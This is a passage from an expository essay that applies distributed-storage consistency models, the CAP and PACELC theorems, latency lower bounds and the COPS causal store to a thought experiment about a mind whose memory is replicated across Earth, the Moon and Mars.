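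In Kaempfer's restatement of the definition, each site has its own sequence, which contains all of that site's operations and the other sites' writes, but not their reads. Each read must return the latest value written before it in the sequence, and the sequence must respect the causality order. Concurrent writes may appear in a different order in different sites' sequences.

This permits the swap. Earth's sequence is "write Ada, read Ada, write Ben, read Ben", and Mars's is "write Ben, read Ben, write Ada, read Ada". Neither site had read the other's promise before making its own, so the two promises have no causal order. The two sites have received the same writes but hold different values, so the mind has not converged, and the definition never requires it to.

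Causal consistency forbids the tunnel history. The Moon read Earth's "bridge: out" before it wrote "route: tunnel", and Mars read the Moon's plan before it looked up the bridge. Earth's write therefore precedes Mars's last read in the causality order, and that read should have returned "out". If Mars had looked up the bridge before the route, we could place Earth's write between the two reads, and the history would be causal.

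The formula for causal consistency in *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* rules out the swap because it settles all conflicts between writes by one total order. Earth's last read would require Ben to come later in that order, and Mars's would require Ada to come later. Jepsen notes that a version of causal consistency by Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin lets whoever builds the system decide how to handle concurrent writes.

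In a causally consistent mind, a conclusion would never become available at a site before the beliefs it was drawn from. Everything else the concluding site had read or written beforehand would also have to be available there first, whether or not it was relevant. But the sites could hold conflicting beliefs about the ship indefinitely if they had formed them independently.

Rival beliefs require concurrent writes, which a mind could avoid. Kaempfer sketches a proof that if a program never produces concurrent writes on sequentially consistent memory, all its histories on causal memory are also sequentially consistent. A mind could meet this condition by letting only one site at a time make changes and passing the permission from site to site through the shared store.

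### PRAM consistency

Lipton and Sandberg proposed PRAM ("pipelined RAM") in 1988. Each site again has its own sequence, made up of its own operations and every site's writes. The sequence now only has to keep each site's operations in the order that site issued them. It no longer has to respect the order created by chains that run through several sites.

PRAM therefore permits the tunnel history. Mars's sequence can have the Moon's plan first, then Mars's two reads, then Earth's news about the bridge. The Moon wrote its plan because of that news, but PRAM doesn't order writes from different sites. If Earth had written "bridge: out" and then "route: tunnel", PRAM would not allow Mars to read the second write and then miss the first.

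A system satisfies PRAM consistency if each site's messages arrive in the order it sent them and every site applies them on arrival. In a mind built this way, each part would receive any other part's messages in order. But it could receive an answer before the question, or a plan before the news that prompted it, if the two came from different parts.

### Session guarantees

A *session* is a series of operations that belong together, such as those of one person who uses several servers in turn. In 1994, Terry and colleagues described four guarantees for sessions. The mental counterpart of a session is a single train of thought that begins at one site and continues at another. It may reach the second site before the store updates it relies on have arrived.

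| Guarantee | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | Reads take account of all earlier writes in the session | A train of thought promises the ship to Ada on Earth, moves to the Moon and finds no promise there |
| Monotonic reads | Later reads take account of every write that earlier reads had taken into account | It reads "Ada" on the Moon, moves to Mars and reads "nobody" |
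| Monotonic writes | Every site applies the session's writes in the order the session made them | It plans delivery for Tuesday and then changes this to Friday, but Mars applies the changes in reverse and keeps Tuesday |
| Writes follow reads | A write counts as later than the writes the session had already read, and no site gets it without them | It reads "bridge: out" and writes "route: tunnel", but Mars gets only the plan |

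Each guarantee works independently of the others. If a mind has only the first, a train of thought that made the promise will always find it again, but one that read about the promise on the Moon may not find it on Mars. To enforce a guarantee, the train of thought can carry a vector that records what it has read and written. A store that lags behind this vector has to catch up before it answers.

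According to *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems*, Brzezinski and colleagues proved in 2003 that the first three guarantees together are equivalent to PRAM, and in 2004 that causal consistency includes all four. The last row of the table repeats the tunnel history and explains why PRAM allows it.

A mind with all four guarantees for each train of thought would have continuity within each one. Two trains of thought that started at different sites could still disagree about who gets the ship.

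### Eventual consistency

Eventual consistency requires only that all reads sooner or later return the same value if writing stops. It permits all three histories, and even allows Earth to promise the ship to Ada, look the promise up a moment later, and find the ship promised to nobody. Every level from PRAM upwards forbids that last case.

No finite record can show a violation, because the sites might still agree later. The rule excludes only infinite histories, such as one in which writing has stopped and Earth keeps reading Ben forever while Mars keeps reading Ada.

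A mind may never stop changing its beliefs, and then a condition on what happens after the last write would require nothing of it. Burckhardt's formal version, which *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* adopts, avoids this by requiring that only a finite number of later operations at each site miss any given write. A mind that thinks without pause can meet this condition, but the number has no upper limit, so a site could still miss a write for a billion operations or a century.

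The final agreed state may also include only part of what the store's users did, as Shapiro and Sutra (2018) note in *Database consistency models*. The ship's mind could settle everywhere on Ada and lose the promise to Ben. *Strong eventual consistency* adds convergence, which means that sites agree as soon as they have the same information, but that information may still take any finite time to arrive.

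With only eventual consistency, the parts of a mind might disagree at any given moment. The mind could base a decision on a plan without having the reasons for it, or on a situation it had already changed.

### Beliefs managed separately

A large mind might manage its beliefs separately, using different methods for different kinds of content. Even if each belief meets a given consistency level on its own, the mind as a whole may not, depending on the level.

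If the history of each item is linearizable, so is the history of the whole mind. Herlihy and Wing prove this property and call it *locality*. In a linearizable history of a single item, we can assign every operation an instant between its start and its end. The instants for all the items lie on the same clock, so sorting the operations by instant gives one sequence for the whole mind. Herlihy and Wing's own proof instead merges the sequences of the individual items with the real-time order and shows that the result can't contain a loop.

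Sequential consistency lacks this property. Suppose the mind keeps two items, "Earth's claim" and "Mars's claim", both empty at first. A site that wants to promise the ship must first record its own claim, then look up the other site's, and may go ahead only if that one is empty. Consider the following history:

- Earth records its claim and finds Mars's claim empty.
- Mars records its claim and finds Earth's claim empty.

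Each item is sequentially consistent by itself, because we can place the read that found it empty before the write. But no single order works for both items. Earth recorded its claim, then looked up Mars's and found it empty, so Mars must have recorded its claim after Earth looked. Mars then looked up Earth's claim and found it empty, so Earth must have recorded its claim after Mars looked. That order is circular, so the whole history is not sequentially consistent, and both sites promise the ship. Herlihy and Wing demonstrate the same circularity with two queues.

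If both items had been linearizable, the site that finished recording its claim last would have looked for the other claim only after both were on record, and would have found it. Both sites might find a claim and hold back, so the mind would still need a way to break ties, but it couldn't promise the ship twice. Sequential consistency for the whole store would also prevent the double promise, but the mind would have to manage both claims under a common order. With linearizability, it could manage each one independently.

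### Changes to several beliefs at once

Even under linearizability, Earth and Mars can both read "nobody" before either of them writes. A single sequence of two reads followed by two writes meets all three conditions. This is possible because making a promise consists of a check and a change, which linearizability treats as separate operations.

For a single item, the mind could combine the read and the write in one operation. *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Model of Non-transactional Consistency Levels* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2024) includes an operation of this kind, in which the new value depends on the value read. If "write Ada if the holder is nobody" is one operation, sequential consistency is enough to prevent the double promise, because the ship already has a holder for whichever attempt comes second in the common order.

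Many decisions involve more than one item. Suppose the ship has 5 tonnes of fuel, 4 of them reserved for the delivery, and the reserve must never exceed the fuel on board. Earth checks both figures and sells a tonne, which leaves 4. Mars checks both figures and raises the reserve to 5 to allow for a detour. Each decision was permissible by itself, but the ship now has 4 tonnes of fuel and a reserve of 5. The history is still linearizable if both sites checked the figures before either wrote.

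Database engineers call a group of operations that belong together a *transaction*. A history is *serializable* if its results are the same as if the transactions had run one after another. The fuel history is not serializable, because if Earth's transaction had run first, Mars would have read 4 tonnes of fuel, and if Mars's had run first, Earth would have read a reserve of 5. Shapiro and Sutra call this anomaly *write skew* and point out that *snapshot isolation*, a widely used and slightly weaker model, allows it because the two transactions write different items.

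A transaction should also take effect completely or not at all. If the mind gives the ship to Ben instead of Ada, it has to change both the belief about the holder and the plan for the delivery. Otherwise, Mars could read that Ben is the holder but that the ship is to go to Ada, a combination no site decided on.

Under serializability, two transactions can reach a point where they can't both finish. Once Earth and Mars have both read the old fuel figures, one of them must abandon its decision and start again. A mind can do this with a decision it has kept to itself, but starting again doesn't bring back a tonne of fuel that has already left the ship. Linearizability avoids this drawback, because an operation that is defined for every state of the item never has to wait for another to finish. Herlihy and Wing emphasise that this is a property of the rule, and that a particular implementation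 may still make operations wait.

Serializability also says nothing about real time. *Strict serializability* adds the requirement that a transaction which ended before another started must come first, and linearizability is the special case in which every transaction is a single operation on a single item. Without the addition, a serializable history need not even be causal. If we treat the five operations of the tunnel history as five transactions, they could have run in this order:

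1. The Moon writes "route: tunnel".
2. Mars reads "route: tunnel".
3. Mars reads "bridge: open".
4. Earth writes "bridge: out".
5. The Moon reads "bridge: out".

The results match those of the actual history, although the Moon now writes its plan before it reads the news that led to it. If we instead treat each site's two operations as a single transaction, no serial order produces the same results. So what serializability protects depends on which operations the mind treats as a single decision.

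### Why the levels do not form a single scale

Some of the levels form a scale. According to Jepsen, strict serializability implies linearizability, which implies sequential consistency, which implies causal consistency, which implies PRAM. The last two implications follow from the definitions. If a single sequence works for every site, removing the other sites' reads gives each site a causal sequence. A sequence that respects the causality order also respects the order at each site.

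Other levels are incomparable, meaning that each permits something the other forbids. Linearizability and serializability are one such pair. The fuel history satisfies only the first, and the late news, with each operation as its own transaction, satisfies only the second. Causal consistency and convergence are also incomparable. The swap is causally consistent but violates convergence. The tunnel history violates causal consistency, but the sites can still converge when Earth's message reaches Mars.

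Hu and colleagues define their levels by two separate choices. The first is whether the operations must form a single chain or may branch, and if they branch, whether a read must take account of all the branches. The second is what the order must respect: real time, causality, the order at each site, or nothing. In the swap, a read that takes account of both branches would return both Ada and Ben, or a value computed from them by a fixed rule. Earth and Mars would then give the same answer without having agreed on which promise came first.

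"Degrees of unity" is therefore only a partly accurate description of these levels. A sequentially consistent mind has more access unity than a causally consistent one, because it excludes every disagreement that the other excludes and some more. But if one mind permits the swap and forbids the tunnel history, and another does the reverse, neither is more unified in every respect. The first always has the reasons for its plans available, though its sites may disagree about the ship forever. The second mind's sites will eventually agree, but until then it may follow plans without knowing what prompted them.

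Shapiro and Sutra also divide consistency models into strong and weak. A model is strong if processes that may fail can use the store to agree on a value. Under linearizability, sequential consistency or either form of serializability, the sites can do this with a shared list. Each adds its proposal, and all adopt the first entry. Under eventual consistency, each site may see its own proposal first until it has chosen, so the sites may choose different values. Causal consistency is also weak. Sites that can only read and overwrite values cannot guarantee agreement this way, even if the store is strongly consistent. A mind with a weakly consistent memory could share nearly all its beliefs and still be unable to guarantee a joint decision through that memory alone.

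In the table below, strict serializability, linearizability, sequential consistency, causal consistency and PRAM form a chain from strongest to weakest. Serializability, the session guarantees and eventual consistency are not part of this chain. Each of the first three session guarantees, taken alone, is weaker than PRAM, but the fourth, "writes follow reads", rules out the tunnel history, which PRAM allows.

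| Level | What it guarantees | Disagreement it permits | Mental counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict serializability | Transactions appear to run one after another, in real-time order | None about completed decisions | One thinker who finishes each decision before the next |
| Serializability | Transactions appear to run one after another, in some order | A site may decide from an old state, even one that precedes its own changes | Decisions that fit together but may rest on outdated beliefs |
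| Linearizability | Each operation appears to happen at one instant between its start and its end | None about a single completed change, but related items may not match | An up-to-date memory for each belief, with no protection for decisions that involve several |
| Sequential consistency | All sites share one order of operations | Some sites lag behind others | The same changes of belief everywhere, at different times |
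| Causal consistency | Every site sees causally related writes in order | Sites may order independent changes differently, possibly for ever | Plans that arrive with their reasons, and rival beliefs that may persist |
| PRAM | Every site sees each other site's writes in the order they were made | A response may arrive before what prompted it | An orderly account from each part, but no orderly account of the whole |
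| Session guarantees | A session keeps track of its own reads and writes | Different sessions may see different states | Continuity within one train of thought |
| Eventual consistency | If writing stops, all sites end with the same values | Any disagreement, for any finite time | Agreement at some unknown future time |

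## What strong consistency costs: CAP, PACELC and latency bounds

In a linearizable mind, Mars could never find the ship free after Earth had finished promising it to Ada. The CAP theorem shows that no design can guarantee this and also have every site answer during a partition. Other results set a minimum on how long reads and writes take, even when every message arrives.

### The CAP theorem

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), proved a version of this for a single stored value that sites can read and overwrite. They define the three properties as follows:

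- *Consistency* is linearizability.
- *Availability* means that every request to a working site gets a response. There is no limit on how long the response may take.
- *Partition tolerance* means that the other two properties must hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The proof compares three runs of the same system. Suppose nobody holds a promise at first, the link between Earth and Mars is down, and the Moon does not participate.

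1. Earth writes "Ada", and Mars does nothing. Availability requires the write to finish, although no message gets through to Mars.
2. Earth does nothing, and Mars reads the holder. Availability requires a response, and the only correct one is "nobody".
3. Earth writes "Ada" as in the first run. After the write has finished, Mars reads the holder. Mars has received exactly what it received in the second run, so it again answers "nobody". Linearizability requires "Ada".

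Making the Mars site more intelligent would not help. If it guessed that Earth had made a promise, it would be wrong in the second run. The mind can avoid the wrong answer only if one site waits. Either Earth does not finish its write until Mars has confirmed it, or Mars does not answer until the link works again.

Gilbert and Lynch also show that any two of the properties are compatible, sometimes trivially. Partitions don't affect a system that ignores every request, which is consistent because it never gives a wrong answer, or one that always returns the initial value, which is available. A more useful design keeps the main copy at one site, where the other sites send their requests. It is always consistent, and it is available as long as messages arrive.

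This first version of the theorem assumes that the sites have no clocks and that messages can take any length of time. The mind then can't guarantee linearizability even in runs where every message arrives. Mars can't tell a lost message from a slow one, so at some point it has to answer without the message from Earth, which may arrive a second later.

Clocks remove this second difficulty. Gilbert and Lynch also consider sites with timers and messages that either arrive within a known time or get lost. This model is reasonable for planets because astronomers can calculate the distances between them. Suppose Earth has the main copy and Mars sends it a query about the ship at 12:04. The reply is due at 12:24, plus processing time. If it doesn't come, a message has been lost, and Mars can answer from its own old copy. This mind is linearizable whenever the link works and gives outdated answers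 only when the link fails. The main theorem still holds, because a timer can show that a message is missing but not what was in it.

Gilbert and Lynch also limit how long the disagreement can last after the link recovers. They call a system *delayed-t consistent* if, once all messages have been getting through for longer than a time t, later operations reflect every operation that finished before that period began. Their algorithm does this by resending updates until every site has confirmed them. It needs t to be at least four timeouts, which is 80 minutes if Mars waits 20 minutes for each reply. With t set to one day, Mars might still believe the ship is free when a conjunction ends, but not after more than a day of normal contact.

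### From "two out of three" to PACELC

Brewer himself, in 2012, called it misleading to summarise the theorem as a choice of two properties out of three, as engineers often do and Takahashi does. A mind that spans two planets can't avoid partitions, so it can choose only what its sites do when one occurs. While the link works, the theorem does not require it to give up consistency or availability. The choice can also differ from one operation or item of data to the next.

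*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) reports that many authors now prefer to state the theorem conditionally: a system can be both consistent and available when there is no partition, but must choose between the two when there is one.

Brewer also pointed out that, in practice, a partition depends on a time limit. When a site has waited as long as it can, it must either abandon the operation or go ahead without a reply, whether the link is broken or slow. By this standard, a site on Mars is cut off from Earth for every decision due in less than 20 minutes.

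Database researcher Daniel Abadi added a question about delay to the one about partitions and named the result PACELC. DBMS2's *Daniel Abadi on NoSQL design tradeoffs* (2010) quotes his original proposal: if there is a partition (P), how does the system trade availability (A) against consistency (C)? Else (E), how does it trade latency (L), the time an operation takes, against consistency (C)? The survey *NoSQL Databases* (2020) notes that a formal proof has since appeared.

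The two questions allow four combinations. If Earth has the main copy of the ship's record, Mars could follow any of these policies:

| Type | While the link works | While the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| PC/EC | Mars asks Earth before every answer or promise | Mars gives no answers and makes no promises |
| PA/EC | Mars asks Earth before every answer or promise | Mars relies on its own copy |
| PC/EL | Mars answers from its own copy but asks Earth before promising | Mars still answers from its own copy but makes no promises |
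| PA/EL | Mars relies on its own copy for both | Mars does the same |

The "PC" in PC/EL means only that a partition doesn't lower consistency below its usual level, which in this case already allows Mars to give outdated answers. PC/EL may look contradictory if "PC" is read as meaning that the mind becomes more consistent when the link fails.

For a mind on two planets, the second question matters more. Conjunctions interrupt the link for at most 16 days about every 26 months, or about 2 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the 20-minute round trip delays every exchange.

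### How long reads and writes must take

Let r be the longest time a read can take, w the longest time a write can take, and d the message delay. Under sequential consistency,

r + w ≥ d.

The bound goes back to *PRAM* (Sandberg and Lipton, 1988), which proposed a weaker model as a faster and cheaper alternative. Attiya and Welch proved the bound in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* (1994), assuming that all clocks agree perfectly, every message takes exactly d, and processing within a site takes no time. These assumptions make coordination easier for the mind, so the bound also holds under worse conditions.

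The proof can reuse the example of the two claims to the ship. At noon, each site records its own claim and then looks up the other's. If r + w is less than 10 minutes, both sites finish before any message arrives, so each finds the other's claim empty. This is the circular history that sequential consistency forbids.

The two sites can split the wait unequally. Let e be the time Earth needs for one write and one read, and m the time Mars needs. If e + m were less than 2d, we could choose starting times so that each site finished before it heard from the other, and the same contradiction would follow. So e + m must be at least 2d. This bound follows from Attiya and Welch's proof, though they do not state it as a theorem. With a delay of 10 minutes, each site could take 10 minutes, or Earth could act instantly while Mars took 20.

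Under the same favourable assumptions, even linearizability requires only the minimum delay. In one of Attiya and Welch's algorithms, Earth announces its promise at 12:00, and every site enters it at exactly 12:10. The Moon receives it after 1.3 seconds but must wait almost 10 minutes to enter it. Reads are then instantaneous everywhere, and writes take 10 minutes. Another algorithm makes writes instantaneous and every read take 10 minutes.

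Promising the ship only once requires a check and a change in a single operation. Attiya and Welch's result for queues applies here if a queue holds a single token and a site may promise the ship only after removing it. They prove that under sequential consistency, removing an item takes at least d in the worst case, even with perfect clocks. If it always took less, Earth and Mars could both remove the same token before hearing from each other. Their algorithm achieves exactly d. If Earth tries to remove the token at 12:00, it can promise the ship at 12:10, because it would have heard about any earlier attempt by Mars by then. With Lamport's queue, which doesn't use synchronised clocks, Earth would have to wait until 12:14.

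Attiya and Welch also bound reads and writes separately for sites whose clocks run at the right speed but may show different times. Each message now takes between d − u and d, where u is the *uncertainty* of the delay. Linearizability then requires the following:

- The longest read takes at least u/4 if two or more sites read the item and another site writes it.
- The longest write takes at least u/2 if two or more sites write the item and another site reads it.

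They prove both bounds by shifting events in time. Suppose every write took less than u/2. Earth writes "Ada", Mars writes "Ben" u/2 later, and the Moon then reads "Ben". We then move all events on Earth later by u/2 and all events on Mars earlier by u/2, along with their clocks. If we chose the original delays suitably, the new delays are all still in the permitted range. No site can detect the change, so the Moon still reads "Ben". But Mars's write now finishes before Earth's begins, so the Moon should have read "Ada".

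On many computer networks, congestion makes the longest delays much longer than the shortest, so u is nearly as large as d. Kleppmann therefore simplifies both bounds to a time proportional to d. Between planets, the delay is long but predictable. If the uncertainty is 0.1 seconds, the bounds are 0.025 seconds for a read and 0.05 seconds for a write. But linearizability implies sequential consistency, so a read and a write together still need 10 minutes. The separate bounds become important when the link is unreliable. If a fault could hold up any message for four days without warning, the longest read would take at least a day and the longest write at least two.

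These separate bounds do not apply to sequential consistency. Even without synchronised clocks, Attiya and Welch's algorithms can make either reads or writes instantaneous, while the other operation takes at most 2d.

### A hall, a planet and two planets

The bound r + w ≥ d lets us compare minds of different sizes. The figures below are calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum. The last column gives the number of write-then-read pairs that a single train of thought could complete if each pair took the minimum time in the third column.

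| Sites | Distance | Minimum for a read plus a write | Pairs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite ends of a hall | 100 metres | 0.33 microseconds | 3 million a second |
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 20,000 km along the surface | 67 milliseconds | 15 a second |
| Earth and Mars | 180 million km | 10 minutes | 144 a day |

Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, so a cable halfway around the Earth would raise the minimum delay between its ends to about a tenth of a second. The minimum delay between Earth and Mars varies with the distance between the planets.

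How much these waits matter depends on how fast the mind thinks. If a site performs a billion steps a second, the wait is about 330 steps across the hall and 600 billion across the distance to Mars. For a fast enough mind, even the wait across a hall would be too long for its sites to consult each other often.

### Kleppmann's critique

Kleppmann mainly objects that CAP's definitions don't match what engineers care about. Its definition of availability, for example, has no time limit. If every outage ends eventually, Mars can wait 16 days for a conjunction to end and then read "Ada", and the mind still counts as both linearizable and available. The first version of the theorem is therefore valid only if a partition can last forever. But then the news about Ada might never reach Mars, so eventual consistency would be impossible too. Taken literally, the theorem doesn't show that weak consistency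 has any advantage over strong consistency.

He offers a more careful version that distinguishes linearizability from eventual consistency. Every operation must finish even if no message ever arrives, but the system must be consistent only in runs where all messages eventually arrive. Linearizability is still impossible, because a site may have to answer before it receives an update from another site, but eventual consistency is possible because sites can correct themselves later. Kleppmann accepts this as "the key result of CAP", though he doubts that it is very interesting.

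The definition also requires an answer from every working site, even an isolated one. Brewer and his co-author Armando Fox had originally required only that a user can always reach some copy. But a failed site doesn't have to answer at all, so a mind could meet the definition by shutting down every site as soon as the link broke.

As a result, many practical systems are neither "CP" (consistent during a partition) nor "AP" (available during one). Kleppmann gives the example of a system with a leader that must approve all writes. A user who can reach another copy but not the leader can't write, so the system is not available in the theorem's sense. If the other copies also answer reads without contacting the leader, some answers may be outdated, so the system is not linearizable either. The PC/EL mind in the table above works this way. It may still be a sensible design, since Mars can answer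 questions immediately and never promises a ship that Earth has already promised.

Kleppmann proposes replacing CAP with the question of how an operation's duration depends on message delay. He treats a partition as a very long delay and defines availability as the percentage of requests that succeed within a set time. Suppose a system on Mars consults Earth for every request, and requests are spread evenly over the years. It would be available about 98 per cent of the time with a 30-minute limit, because only conjunctions would interrupt it, but never with a 15-minute limit.

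He summarises the known bounds in these terms:

| Level | Must writes wait for other sites? | Must reads wait for other sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential consistency | Yes | No |
| Causal consistency | No | No |

Sequential consistency also allows the reverse arrangement, with instantaneous writes and slower reads. The table assumes that delays have no upper limit and that clocks are not synchronised. If the clocks agree and every message arrives within a known delay, Attiya and Welch's algorithm allows instantaneous reads under linearizability as well, so the first row is too pessimistic for two planets with a reliable link. But the algorithm relies on each message having arrived once that delay has passed, so it would give wrong answers if the link failed.

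The relevant delay also depends on which sites have to reply. If replies from any two of the three sites are enough, a conjunction delays only the Mars site.

### What a mind can still choose

Others judge CAP less severely than Kleppmann does. Brooker (2014) considers it useful for teaching but thinks its popularity has led people to overstate its value. *The CAP theorem*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, points out that Gilbert and Lynch's result is much less general than Brewer's conjecture. But even the narrower result rules out a specific class of designs.

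Kleppmann's objection about time limits also has a simple answer if decisions have deadlines. Suppose every operation must finish within an hour, and an outage can last more than two hours. Earth can then finish its write, and Mars can start and finish its read, before any message gets through. The proof still works without an endless partition. So if the link can fail for that long, nobody can build a mind in which every site always answers within an hour and no answer is ever out of date.

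The mind can still remain linearizable across any distance if some of its sites wait, so the theorem does not force it to accept weak consistency. The latency bounds also quantify Takahashi's limit on an agent's guaranteed response speed, but only for the items that the agent keeps strongly consistent. A mind that never waits must use causal consistency or something weaker.

A mind can also make this choice separately for each kind of belief. Linearizability suits this because it holds for a group of items whenever it holds for each one. The main copy of the ship's record could be on Earth, and that of a Mars rover's route could be on Mars. Earth could then promise the ship immediately, and Mars could redirect the rover immediately, but each would have to wait 20 minutes to consult or change the other's item. For the weather on Mars, Earth might use its latest report if an error of a few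 minutes did no harm. But if the ship should be promised only when the rover was free to load it, the decision would depend on both main copies, and neither site could make it safely without waiting for the other.

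## Causal consistency and constant availability

A site that always answers at once can't take into account what other sites have just done, but it can control when it shows the updates it receives. If it holds back each update until all the updates that led to it have arrived, its answers may be out of date, but it never shows an effect before its cause. *Don't Settle for Eventual* (Lloyd, Freedman and colleagues, 2011) describes a store called COPS that does this for web services running in several data centres.

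### One write from start to finish

COPS keeps a full copy of the data in every data centre. The nearest data centre completes each read or write, then sends writes to the others in the background. Each copy is linearizable, since messages within a data centre take very little time. A mind built this way would be strongly consistent on each planet and causally consistent between planets.

The tunnel history, in which the Moon plans a new route because a bridge on Mars is out, shows how the store works.

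| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:00 | Earth writes "bridge: out" as version 7 and sends it to the Moon and Mars, but the message to Mars gets lost |
| 15:01 | The Moon reads version 7, writes "route: tunnel" as version 8 and sends it to the others |
| 15:11 | The plan reaches Mars, which still has "bridge: open" |
| 15:20 | Earth has received no confirmation from Mars and sends its news again |
| 15:30 | "Bridge: out" reaches Mars |

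The Moon's write goes through five steps:

1. The train of thought that makes the plan carries a list of what it has read since its last write. The list becomes the plan's *dependencies*, which here consist of "bridge, version 7".
2. The Moon stores the plan and numbers it with a Lamport clock, so an effect always has a higher number than its cause. The write is now finished, and the Moon can carry on thinking.
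3. In the background, the Moon sends the plan to Mars with its number and its dependencies.
4. Mars checks whether it has version 7 of "bridge". It doesn't, so it keeps the plan out of sight.
5. At 15:30 Mars enters the news about the bridge. The check now succeeds, and Mars releases the plan.

A write's list of dependencies can stay short. If the Moon then writes "departure: Friday", it only has to list the plan, because no site shows the plan without the news about the bridge. In tests by Lloyd and colleagues, writes had one to four of these *nearest dependencies* on average. The median read took 0.37 milliseconds and the median write 0.57. The "data centres" in these tests were parts of a single cluster, but greater distances shouldn't lengthen these times much, because no operation waits for another site.

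### When a dependency is late

Between 15:11 and 15:30, Mars answers every question immediately, and its answers agree with each other. It says that the bridge is open and that the route goes over it. But a rover that leaves at 15:15 drives towards a broken bridge, even though the plan that would have redirected it is already on Mars. A PRAM mind would have shown the plan at once and sent the rover through the tunnel. Causal consistency shows a conclusion only after the reasons for it have arrived, so it sometimes withholds a correct conclusion.

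The wait has no upper limit. If Earth were destroyed before it could resend the news, Mars would never release the plan unless the Moon passed on its own copy. COPS also loses any writes that a destroyed data centre had not yet sent out. Lloyd and colleagues regard this loss as an inevitable result of finishing writes before other data centres have them.

Even a causally consistent store can mislead a site that reads several items one after another. Suppose Mars looks up the bridge at 15:29 and the route at 15:31. It reads "open" and then "tunnel", so it now combines the new plan with the old state of the bridge. An extended version, COPS-GT, can read a group of items together in at most two rounds, both within the site:

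- The first round fetches the latest version of each item, along with its dependencies. Here it might return the old "bridge: open" and the new plan, which depends on version 7 of "bridge".
- The second round fetches any newer versions that those dependencies name. Version 7 must already be on Mars, since Mars would not otherwise have released the plan.

### The strongest guarantee without waiting

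Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin, in *Consistency, Availability, and Convergence*, proved in 2011 how much a store can guarantee if no site ever waits for another. They consider stores with two properties:

- *Always available*: every read and write finishes, whichever messages get lost.
- *One-way convergent*: two sites can reach agreement even if messages travel in only one direction at a time. First one site gets its updates through to the other, then the other gets its updates through to the first. If neither writes anything new, both now read the same values.

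Such a store can guarantee *real-time causal consistency*, and no such store can guarantee anything stronger. This model adds to causal consistency the rule that if one operation ended before another started, the order may not put the second before the first. A read returns all the latest concurrent writes. Once the promises to Ada and Ben have both arrived, a read returns both names, and a separate rule can then choose between them.

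The theorem must require some form of convergence. Otherwise, the sites could stop communicating and each return only its own latest writes. Such a store is always available and counts as stronger than causal consistency because it permits fewer histories, but it would be useless as the memory of a single mind.

For the impossibility half, suppose a stronger store never produces a certain history that real-time causal consistency allows. We try to force the store to produce it by having the sites carry out the same operations and letting messages through only where the history requires one site's write to be visible at another. Availability guarantees that every operation finishes, and one-way convergence guarantees that the sender eventually sends enough for the receiver to catch up. A site can't return a write it has never received, so the store can avoid the history only by returning just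 one write where the history has a read returning two concurrent writes.

Suppose the Moon has received both promises but returns only "Ada". The store has then treated the promise to Ada as the later one and let it replace the promise to Ben. Now suppose we repeat the run, but Earth finishes its promise to Ada before Mars starts its promise to Ben. No message passes between the two promises and the clocks are unreliable, so the sites can't detect the change, and the Moon again returns only "Ada". The store has now placed Mars's promise before Earth's, even though Earth's finished first. This violates real-time causal consistency, so the store can't guarantee anything stronger.

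For the other half, Mahajan and colleagues describe a store that achieves this level. Each write carries a vector clock, and every site regularly sends its log of writes to every other site. A newly received write replaces only the writes that happened before it.

The proof assumes that messages can be lost, reordered or delayed for any finite time. It also assumes that reads leave the stored data unchanged, that the store orders writes without looking at their content, and that clocks may run at different speeds. Planets with well-synchronised clocks don't meet the last condition, so their sites could tell the proof's two runs apart. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a somewhat stronger guarantee for them.

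One-way convergence is also essential. If sites had to converge only when messages could travel in both directions, they could agree on an order for concurrent writes during the exchange, which would make stronger models possible. Mahajan and colleagues found only artificial examples of such models.

Finally, sites may lose messages but must not send false ones. If a corrupted Moon site could send Earth and Mars different accounts of its past, no store with these two properties could guarantee even causal consistency. For this case, Mahajan and colleagues propose a weaker consistency level that treats the Moon's contradictory writes as if separate sites had made them.

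### Several models called the strongest

Writers often oversimplify such results. For example, several stronger versions of causal consistency are available during partitions, and they strengthen it in different ways, but *The potential dangers of causal consistency and an explicit solution* (Bailis, Fekete and Ghodsi, 2012) calls causal consistency itself the strongest model available then.

| Model | What it adds to causal consistency |
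|---|---|
| Causal+ | All sites resolve conflicting writes in the same way, so they don't disagree permanently |
| Real-time causal | The order never puts an operation before one that had already ended when it started |
| Observable causal | A read returns both of two concurrent writes if the sites could infer from other reads that they were concurrent |
| Transactional causal | Writes in a group become visible together, and all reads in a transaction come from one snapshot |

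COPS provides causal+. Lloyd and colleagues describe real-time causal consistency as stronger than causal+, but *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* classifies the two as incomparable. In the ship example, each level allows something the other forbids. By default, COPS keeps the write with the highest Lamport number. If Earth has been busier than Mars, its promise at noon might get the number 8 and Mars's promise at 12:04 the number 3. All sites then keep Ada, which satisfies causal+ but treats the earlier promise as the later one, and real-time causal consistency forbids that. Conversely, if Earth and Mars never exchange messages, each can read its own promise forever. Causal+ forbids this, but real-time causal consistency allows it because convergence is a separate requirement in the theorem.

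The real-time rule also helps with influences outside the store, such as Ada's radio call to her relative on Mars. It prevents the store from placing the relative's request for a cabin before the promise that led to it.

In 2015, Attiya, Ellen and Morrison introduced observable causal consistency and proved that it is the strongest consistency level that a certain class of highly available stores can guarantee. These stores have *multi-value registers*, whose reads return all the latest concurrent writes. Their reads don't change a site's state, and a site sends messages only because of its own operations, not merely because a message has arrived. COPS is not in this class by default, because its reads return a single value.

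To see how sites could infer concurrency, suppose Earth and Mars each make a diary entry before promising the ship. After its promise, each looks for the other's entry and finds none. If either promise had preceded the other, causal consistency would have made the earlier site's entry visible to the later site. The promises must therefore be concurrent, and a site that has received both has to return both names.

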